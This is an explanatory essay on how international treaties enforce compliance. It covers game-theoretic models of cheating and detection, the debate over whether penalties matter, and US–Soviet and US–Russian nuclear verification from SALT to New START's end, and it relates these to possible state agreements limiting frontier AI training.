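# How international treaties enforce compliance, and whether limits on advanced AI could be enforced

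## What does it mean to enforce a treaty when no authority stands above states?

A treaty is a written agreement in which states take on obligations toward one another under international law. It resembles a contract but is harder to enforce. When a firm breaks a contract, the other side can go to court, and bailiffs can enforce the judgment. The International Court of Justice can press a state to honour a treaty, and the United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. But no body can reliably make a powerful state do something it has decided not to do. States also choose whether to join, and most arms treaties let a member leave on a few months' notice. Even so, some treaties have lasted for decades, including bans on weapons that many of the members could build. Proposals for an international limit on the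 most capable AI systems rest on the hope that states could sustain such an agreement again.

Compliance means doing what a treaty in force requires of a party. It comes in degrees. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a range from technical lapses so minor that nobody calls them violations to a secret weapons programme. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, or leaving it to do what it forbids. A state that withdraws with proper notice and then builds the banned weapon has therefore defected without violating the treaty. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. The judging is often harder, because governments can interpret the same satellite picture differently and have political reasons to do so. Enforcement is anything that raises the penalty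 for defection or reduces the gain from it, from lost trade to military force.

### Agreeing, joining and complying

Before states can enforce a treaty, they have to agree on its terms, and there are nearly always many possible versions, which they rank differently. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models this as a contest in which two states hold out for their preferred terms and then, once one gives way, are tempted to cheat on the deal. In the model, a long future together makes a deal easier to keep, because each side has more to lose from a breakdown. But it also delays agreement, because a slightly better clause would benefit a state for decades and is therefore worth holding out for. Between equally strong states, lopsided deals are harder to keep than even ones, since the state with the worse terms has less reason to comply. If the states expect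 every version of the deal to collapse, they have no reason to negotiate seriously.

The participation problem is how to get states to join a treaty and stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complained that negotiators neglect it. A country has to comply only with treaties it has joined, and one that stays out of a pollution treaty still benefits from the cleaner air, which economists call free riding. Barrett's example was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement. In his view, its negotiators focused on targets and timetables and gave little thought to how to get countries to join or comply. He returned to the problem in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), arguing that a successor to Kyoto would have to enforce both participation and compliance.

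Barrett thinks that getting countries to join a treaty is harder than getting members to comply, because a treaty that deters countries from staying out also deters cheating. The worst a member can do by cheating, he reasons, is to behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty big enough to keep it from leaving is also big enough to deter the worst cheating. Smaller breaches call for smaller penalties, which other countries are more willing to carry out.

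This argument fits pollution better than weapons. A factory that secretly emits a banned gas gains about as much as a factory in a country outside the treaty. A state that secretly builds a banned weapon may gain much more than one that builds it openly, because its rivals keep holding back while it works. Compliance with arms agreements therefore needs a separate explanation.

### The prisoner's dilemma and reciprocity

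The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for describing the temptation to cheat. Suppose states A and B have agreed to stop building a certain missile. Each can comply or cheat, and the table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating whether B complies (5 against 3) or cheats (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

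A court could deter cheating on a treaty by fining the state that cheats. Without a court, states usually rely on reciprocity, where each side complies only as long as the other does. This can work only if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals can leave each other's satellites alone on the tacit understanding that if either shoots one down, it will lose one of its own.

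How much a state must value the future to keep complying depends on the payoffs. Suppose one observed breach ends cooperation for good, the harshest form of reciprocity, and let *d* be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is worth more if *d* is greater than one half. If B needs two rounds to notice the cheating, A gets 5 twice before cooperation ends, and *d* must exceed about 0.71. Fearon calls this delay the detection lag. In his model, enforcement is a problem only because of this lag, since cheating would bring no gain if states could detect and answer a breach instantly.

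Reciprocity has limits. Game theorists have proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to end cooperation, but Barrett doubts that the proof carries over to treaties. After a breach, every party would gain by renegotiating, so a threat to abandon the agreement permanently is hard to believe. With three or more parties, there may be no believable threat that sustains full cooperation. When a treaty has many members, it is also hard for them to retaliate against the violator alone. If one country resumes polluting and the others respond by polluting too, they hurt the countries that kept their word as well as the violator. Reciprocity also depends on being able to retaliate later, so it would fail if a violator gained enough to put itself beyond the reach of retaliation.

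### When compliance pays

The same logic fits into a single line once the chance of getting caught comes in explicitly. Let *G* be what a party gains by cheating successfully, *p* the chance that others catch it in time, and *L* the loss that their response then inflicts. Assume that a party caught in time forfeits its gain. It complies if

(1 − *p*)*G* < *pL*.

A party complies only when its expected gain from cheating undetected, *G*(1 − *p*), is less than its expected loss from getting caught, *Lp*, where *p* is the chance of detection. This means that *p* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 100 and *L* is 50, the threshold is two thirds, and doubling *L* to 100 lowers it to one half. Better inspection can therefore make up for a weaker response to violations, and vice versa, up to a point. Game theorists have studied richer versions of this problem, known as inspection games, since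 arms control analysts took it up in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

The trade-off no longer holds when the response does the violator no harm. If *L* is zero, only certain detection will deter. Iklé (1960) recognised this early in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND research memorandum, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect a secret test. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the fuller argument that Iklé published in 1961. Iklé distinguished measures that merely restore the pre-treaty military balance from measures that leave the violator worse off. A cheat who expects only restoration can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence therefore required the injured states to pay more for defence and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé was pessimistic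 about whether they would.

So *L* is the response a violator expects, whatever the treaty threatens. Punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, and the injured government may value its other dealings with the violator more. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. The size of the response needed depends on what the violator stands to gain and need not match the harm done to the victim. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) draws this distinction. Scholars dispute how much of treaties' good compliance record the threat of punishment explains.

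When a violation is discovered matters as much as whether it is discovered. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection games, defines the critical time as the longest that inspectors can take to discover a violation if the agreement is to meet its purpose. For a weapons ban, it depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state needs after it starts to defect to obtain what the agreement is meant to deny it. If discovery comes after the critical time, the violator keeps its gain, so a state complies only if *G* is less than *pL*. With *G* at 100 and *L* at 50, even certain discovery fails to deter.

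*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds this timing into a model of two countries that agree to hold back on AI. If verification finds secret work at an average rate *m*, and the violator needs a window of length *w* to break out, the chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). In the paper's worked example, a chance of about 32 percent is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, with an average wait of 31 months for detection (which implies a window of about a year). This follows from the condition above when the loss from getting caught is a little over twice the gain from success. At that level of detection, a state that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent within the same window would take verification that finds secret work after about five months on average. But each country will accept verification only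 while its burden is smaller than the benefit of cooperation, so a scheme strict enough to secure compliance may drive away the states it needs as members.

The condition leaves out several reasons states comply with treaties. A government that breaks a treaty damages its reputation, which makes other governments warier of the next agreement, and states unaffected by the breach may still punish it to protect the practice of keeping treaties. Domestic law also matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires its members to write the ban into national legislation, which gives officials and courts at home their own reasons to uphold it. Revill and colleagues add that some governments come to regard a weapon as unacceptable, in which case *G* was never large.

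The violator may also value the treaty itself. If getting caught ends a treaty that the violator valued at 50, that loss adds to the loss from the response, and the required chance of detection in the first example falls from two thirds to one half. Iklé's cheat breaks even on tails only if it placed no value on the treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity deters cheating only through the loss of the agreement, since the only punishment is the end of cooperation. There are no reliable numbers for any of these quantities, so the condition is most useful for asking which of them a given treaty changed.

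### The treaties

Four bodies of agreement supply most of the evidence.

- **US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control.** The SALT I Interim Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both of 1972, limited long-range nuclear missile launchers and defences against missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which collapsed in 2019, banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, while START (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear weapons.
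- **The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).** Opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, it bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through accounting and inspections known as safeguards.
- **The Montreal Protocol.** States adopted it in 1987, and since 1989 it has restricted the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also contains trade measures, rules that restrict trade with states outside the treaty or in breach of it.
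- **The Biological Weapons Convention.** Opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, it forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, and its small support unit has no mandate to look for violations.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems through training runs, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. A training run uses thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, in data centres for weeks or months, and operating the system afterwards requires more chips. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing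 power. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule requires a training run to be reported or monitored, or bans it. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, so 10,000 of them working at 40 percent of that speed would reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

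## Do enforcement provisions make treaties work?

An enforcement provision is a clause in a treaty that sets a penalty for breaking it, such as a fine, a trade restriction or expulsion. If states weigh the gain from cheating against the expected loss from getting caught, such clauses should make them more likely to comply. But many treaties contain no penalties, and states appear to comply with most of these treaties anyway. Since the early 1990s, some scholars have concluded from this that penalties matter little. Their critics reply that states seldom need penalties because they seldom promise to do anything difficult.

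### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the first view, which its critics call managerial, in *On Compliance*. They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. Doing so would require deciding, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat the claim that states tend to comply as a working assumption, and explain why it is plausible. A government has often spent years shaping a treaty to suit its interests before it signs. Afterwards, its officials follow the treaty much as they follow other rules, since they have no time to recalculate whether each obligation is still worthwhile. An official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who regard the treaty as law.

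If this is right, most breaches must have some cause other than calculated cheating, and Chayes and Chayes suggest three. The first is ambiguous wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When the Nixon administration wanted to reduce imports of Japanese steel, its lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily", and whether this broke the treaty is debatable. The second is lack of capacity. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. The third is delay, because factories and power stations cannot change as fast as the law.

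Punishment would do little about any of these, so Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty can survive a lot of non-compliance. American police generally ignore drivers who exceed the highway speed limit by ten miles an hour, and treaty members can likewise tolerate breaches that do not threaten the treaty's purpose.

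Their examples from arms control fit this picture less well, because the United States did not rely on dialogue alone when nuclear weapons were at stake. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The United States stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But it had also linked progress on further arms agreements to the dispute, which was in effect a penalty. Chayes and Chayes also report that American pressure in the 1970s ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

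### Depth and selection

Downs and colleagues agree that states comply with most treaties, but they think the managerial school draws the wrong conclusion from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that orchestras with less practice choose easier music.

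States choose their treaties in the same way, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. The treaties that exist are an unrepresentative sample of those that states could have made, so comparing them can be badly misleading. Suppose states make 80 easy treaties without penalties and keep 95 percent of them, and make 20 hard treaties with penalties and keep 80 percent. Penalties would seem to reduce compliance. But if, without penalties, states would have kept only 40 percent of the hard treaties, then the penalties doubled compliance with them.

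Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a treaty that obliges a country to halve its tariffs is deep if the country would otherwise have left them unchanged, but shallow if it was going to halve them anyway.

Deep treaties need heavier punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and consider lowering it together. To sustain a cut of 5 percent, each needs only to threaten to suspend the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even a threat to end the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but if the pattern holds, threats to suspend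 or end the deal work only up to a certain depth. Deeper treaties need a penalty from outside the deal, such as sanctions on other trade.

The historical record partly supports this. SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet agreement, had no penalties, but it also allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. As trade obligations grew steadily deeper, states also strengthened the punishments. Under GATT, the losing side could veto a ruling against it. When states created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they agreed that rulings would stand unless every member rejected them.

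The INF Treaty and START are harder to explain, since both required large cuts and neither prescribed sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the cuts are measured against arms production under a Soviet system that no longer existed. This reply fits START, signed in the Soviet Union's last months, better than the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

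In a follow-up article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) also questions whether ambiguity and incapacity are as innocent as the managerial school supposes. Negotiators often write vague clauses on purpose because they cannot agree on precise ones, and a government can later use the vagueness to excuse a violation. Incapacity is partly a choice, since a government decides how much money and attention to give a treaty. If other members respond to a breach by sending aid, governments may conclude that falling behind is no great problem, or even that it benefits them.

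### Evidence from many treaties

The managerial school points out that international bodies rarely punish anyone. Downs answers that punishment could be rare whether or not treaties depend on enforcement, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. He proposes testing instead whether deeper treaties have stronger enforcement provisions, as they should if states believe that deep cooperation needs enforcement.

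To check this, he and his colleagues examined 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five had wording too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement separately for depth and enforcement, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

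The relationship is strong, but Downs calls the depth score "admittedly crude". It measured how far members' behaviour had changed between the signing of the agreement and recent published accounts of its effects, so it includes changes that would have happened without the treaty, for instance because a cleaner technology became cheap. The direction of cause is also unclear. States may have attached penalties to the treaties that required the most of them, as the theory predicts, or the penalties may have produced the change.

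*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects statistically, according to Hoffman's account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). Only about 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, had enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to an interview with one of the researchers in *Do international treaties work?* (Nautilus).

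*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Within these five fields, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference, which counts against the managerial school, since transparency is one of its main remedies.

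This evidence does not fully support the titles. The review covered 53 treaties out of more than 250,000, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of the others may have worked but never been rigorously studied. The review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it has little bearing on the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A large study of a small effect can score as high as a small study of a large one, so the results are a better guide to whether treaties had effects than to how big those effects were.

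It is also unclear which kind of enforcement helped. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped legal penalties and fines with "naming and shaming", a far milder response than expulsion.

Studies that measured change from signing found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. Hoffman infers that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. If penalties were the main cause, one might expect the effects to appear once the treaty was in force and the penalties applied. But governments may have adjusted early in anticipation of the penalties. They may also have signed because they had already decided to change, in which case the treaty did little.

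The broadest evidence on arms control comes from *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels according to the oversight they provide for. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

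The count was produced at a two-day research event at Uppsala University, and its categories seem loose. Wan and colleagues include the SALT agreements in the great era of independent inspection, although each side checked SALT with its own satellites. More importantly, oversight is a form of verification, and a treaty can have inspectors without penalties. The count also doesn't measure whether states kept the agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and is still in force, while the INF Treaty collapsed and New START expired in February 2026, although both provided for on-site inspections.

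None of these studies can establish how much penalties improve compliance, because states decide which treaties have them. A simple comparison will understate the effect of penalties if states put them in the treaties that are hardest to keep, and overstate it if states accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. The ideal test, as Downs says, would compare deep treaties that differ only in whether they have enforcement, but such pairs are rare.

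A change of rules within one field comes closer, since the problem and most of the states involved stay the same. Downs and colleagues discuss one such change, in the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. A missing tank is much easier to detect than a discharge in mid-ocean, and port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Because detection and punishment improved together, the case cannot show which mattered more, but it fits the idea that each has little effect without the other.

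### Why states leave penalties out

Governments sometimes want to be able to break a treaty without a harsh penalty. Downs explains GATT's weak penalties this way. Political leaders expected to gain from free trade in most years, but they knew that struggling industries would press them hard for protection in a severe recession. They therefore accepted penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough that breaking the rules would still be worthwhile in an emergency.

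Strong penalties may also discourage states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that monitoring and enforcement provisions reduce participation in a treaty and that assistance to members increases it. If so, negotiators might do better to start with a weak agreement that many states will join and strengthen it later.

Downs's environmental data give some reason to doubt that strategy. Fourteen of the 50 agreements began with broad membership, soft obligations and little enforcement, and nearly a third of these seem to have achieved nothing. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement in this group achieved deeper cooperation, even after the researchers allowed for size, and membership grew by an average of 308 percent. Seven agreements are too few to be conclusive, and a small, strict group is useful only if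 it can accomplish something before the others join. Downs doubts that such a group always can in security, where an agreement may achieve little without the states most reluctant to join.

States may also leave penalties out of a treaty because they expect to punish violators anyway. Downs scored the 50 agreements only on their formal provisions, so a US–Soviet missile treaty with no sanctions clause would count as unenforced, even if each side expected the other to answer a violation by building more missiles.

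## How did Washington and Moscow keep each other within nuclear limits?

No nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow set a penalty for violations. If one side cheated, the other could complain, build up its own forces or withdraw, in most cases on six months' notice. It could do all of this alone, without going through the Security Council, where either government could veto action against itself.

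The United States responded within a week when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Both countries and Britain had stopped testing in 1958 under an informal moratorium. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it was resuming tests. It had set off three bombs by 5 September, when President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official US account of the diplomacy. The American response only partly matched the Soviet tests, which were in the atmosphere. American atmospheric tests did not resume until the following April.

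A head start of several months is tolerable only if the violator can do little with it. Washington and Moscow both had such large arsenals that a modest breach gained either one very little.

### What 100 hidden warheads would buy

New START, the last treaty in the series, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers carrying a total of at most 1,550 nuclear warheads, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Secretly mounting another 100 warheads on its missiles would have put Russia about 6 percent over the warhead limit.

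The extra warheads would matter most in a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Suppose the United States has 400 missiles in underground silos and 600 warheads on submarines at sea, and Russia needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. Russia can attack every silo with 800 warheads, which it already has under the treaty. It cannot attack the submarines because it does not know where they are, and another 100 warheads would not help it find them. The United States could still destroy Russia's cities with the 600 warheads at sea.

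So *G*, the gain from cheating, is small compared with *L*, the loss from getting caught. If Russia would gain 5 from hiding warheads and lose 50 from getting caught, the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) is about 9 percent, and any higher chance of detection would deter it. Most of that loss would come from the end of the treaty. The United States kept thousands of warheads in storage, which New START did not limit, and could have loaded some onto existing missiles. Russia would then have faced a larger American force and could no longer have sent inspectors to count it.

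Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, 100 hidden warheads would be a monopoly. If they were worth 500, the required chance of detection would rise to 91 percent. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, likewise argue that a state capable of building nuclear weapons quickly needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred than under a limit of zero.

The argument also assumes that enough weapons survive a first strike and reach their targets. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would make extra first-strike warheads more valuable. This is one reason the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty alongside the SALT I limits in 1972. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one per side.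 *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes the Nixon administration as having mixed aims in negotiating the treaty, including military advantage.

The US State Department assessed that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States still stayed in the treaty until it expired.

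### How each side counted the other's weapons

The treaties first limited what each side could see for itself. Missile silos are large, slow to build and immobile, so satellites can photograph them repeatedly. Coe and Vaynman argue that the SALT I talks succeeded, when similar talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and both sides went on to put several warheads on each missile.

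Satellites can monitor a treaty only if the other side does not stop them from working. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for satellites, radars and other equipment a state uses to monitor a treaty without the other side's help. The 1972 agreements prohibited interfering with these systems or deliberately concealing activity in ways that would impede them, so a government could not blind a satellite or cover a silo to hide what it was building. This turned the tacit understanding in Fearon's satellite example into a written obligation, and New START contained the same rules.

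START and New START added data exchange. Each side gave the other a list of its treaty-limited missiles, bombers and launchers, with their locations, updated it twice a year and reported changes in between. By 2021, the two governments had exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The lists made cheating harder because a single unlisted missile was evidence of a breach. American analysts could object to it without first establishing whether Russia had others elsewhere in its territory.

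Inspectors then checked the lists on site. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). In up to ten of these, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

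Inspecting ten missiles a year could have exposed the 100 hidden warheads. Suppose Russia has 400 deployed missiles and adds one undeclared warhead to each of 100 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random, they have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that is overloaded. If Russia instead puts four extra warheads on each of 25 missiles, the chance falls to 48 percent, still far above the 9 percent needed to deter it. But inspectors visited only declared sites, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites and spies to find a missile hidden in a forest.

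Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START and New START. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because successful cheating would not appear in the record. But a large violation would have been difficult to hide for decades from satellites, inspectors and the other side's spies.

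### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman argue that states usually cannot use inspections to escape arms races, because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. For example, an inspector who visits a base to check that it has no banned missiles may learn how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If any monitoring good enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no agreement is possible. In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would be no better off militarily than without an agreement, and both sides would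 save the cost of arming by keeping the agreement.

The INF negotiations fit this account well. The treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night without satellites detecting them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have gained access to stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides accepted that this would miss some violations and signed the treaty in 1987.

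The failure to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963 is a less clear-cut example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI, connects it to Coe and Vaynman's argument. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In 1960 the United States proposed 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The following year the Soviet government withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies".

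In late 1962 the two sides moved closer, partly through a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean believed he had suggested eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets thought he would accept two to four. The meetings had no interpreter. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering two or three. In July, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would allow none, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Three weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

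This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the treaty covered the tests that states could monitor from outside and left out those that required on-site inspections. But four more visits a year seem unlikely to have greatly increased the danger of espionage, and Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev may also have cared more about China than about inspections. Harriman suspected that he wanted a test ban mainly to isolate Beijing, and a treaty without inspections served that purpose.

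### Two breaches

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk looked like a clear violation of the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, hundreds of miles inland and facing across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

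The United States raised the matter in the commission the treaty had set up for such disputes, and publicly called the radar a violation in 1984. It later refused to conclude START while the radar stood. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had plainly violated the treaty. The two governments signed START in 1991.

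An unfinished radar was worth little to the Soviet Union and was too large to hide. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted START and wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way of President Reagan's plan for a large missile defence. So the United States could threaten to withhold something the Soviet Union valued more than the radar.

The ABM Treaty remained in force after this breach until 2002, when the United States lawfully withdrew to build defences the treaty prohibited. Moscow responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement on further cuts that had never entered into force.

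The dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, ended instead with the United States leaving the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, but did not name the missile until 2017. In the American account, Russia had tested the missile at a prohibited range from a fixed launcher, and then at a shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 480 kilometres and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. Within three weeks of withdrawing in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own.

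A missile's range is harder to demonstrate than a radar's position. Inspections under the INF Treaty had also ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so no inspectors were in place when the dispute began. Governments are often reluctant to publish what their intelligence services know. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Carnegie and Carson on how a state that discloses its evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect it next time.

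But better evidence might not have saved the treaty. Revill and colleagues note that consultations can resolve compliance disputes when they have political support. By 2019, neither government had much reason to provide that support. Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty denied them missiles that their neighbours could build. China had never joined the treaty and had deployed many such missiles in Asia, where the United States wanted to have them too. Threatening to end an agreement deters cheating only if the violator wants to keep it.

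### The end of New START

Inspections under New START ended well before the treaty's limits did. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks, but promised to stay within the central limits.

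The United States responded by withholding its own twice-yearly data, notifications and missile-test data, and by suspending inspections of its bases, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. These measures deprived Russia of information but did not restore the information the United States had lost. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, and said it had lost a principal source of information about which Russian weapons had been eliminated or converted.

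In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that an extension would not have benefited the United States because the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

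One weakness of a system based on reciprocity between two states is that it does not bind a third, such as China. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The United States and Russia each had roughly 4,000. When Washington accepts a limit in return for Russian restraint, it also restricts the forces it can aim at China, which gives up nothing. Beijing has little reason to accept a cap while its arsenal is so much smaller, and Moscow wants Britain and France included if China is.

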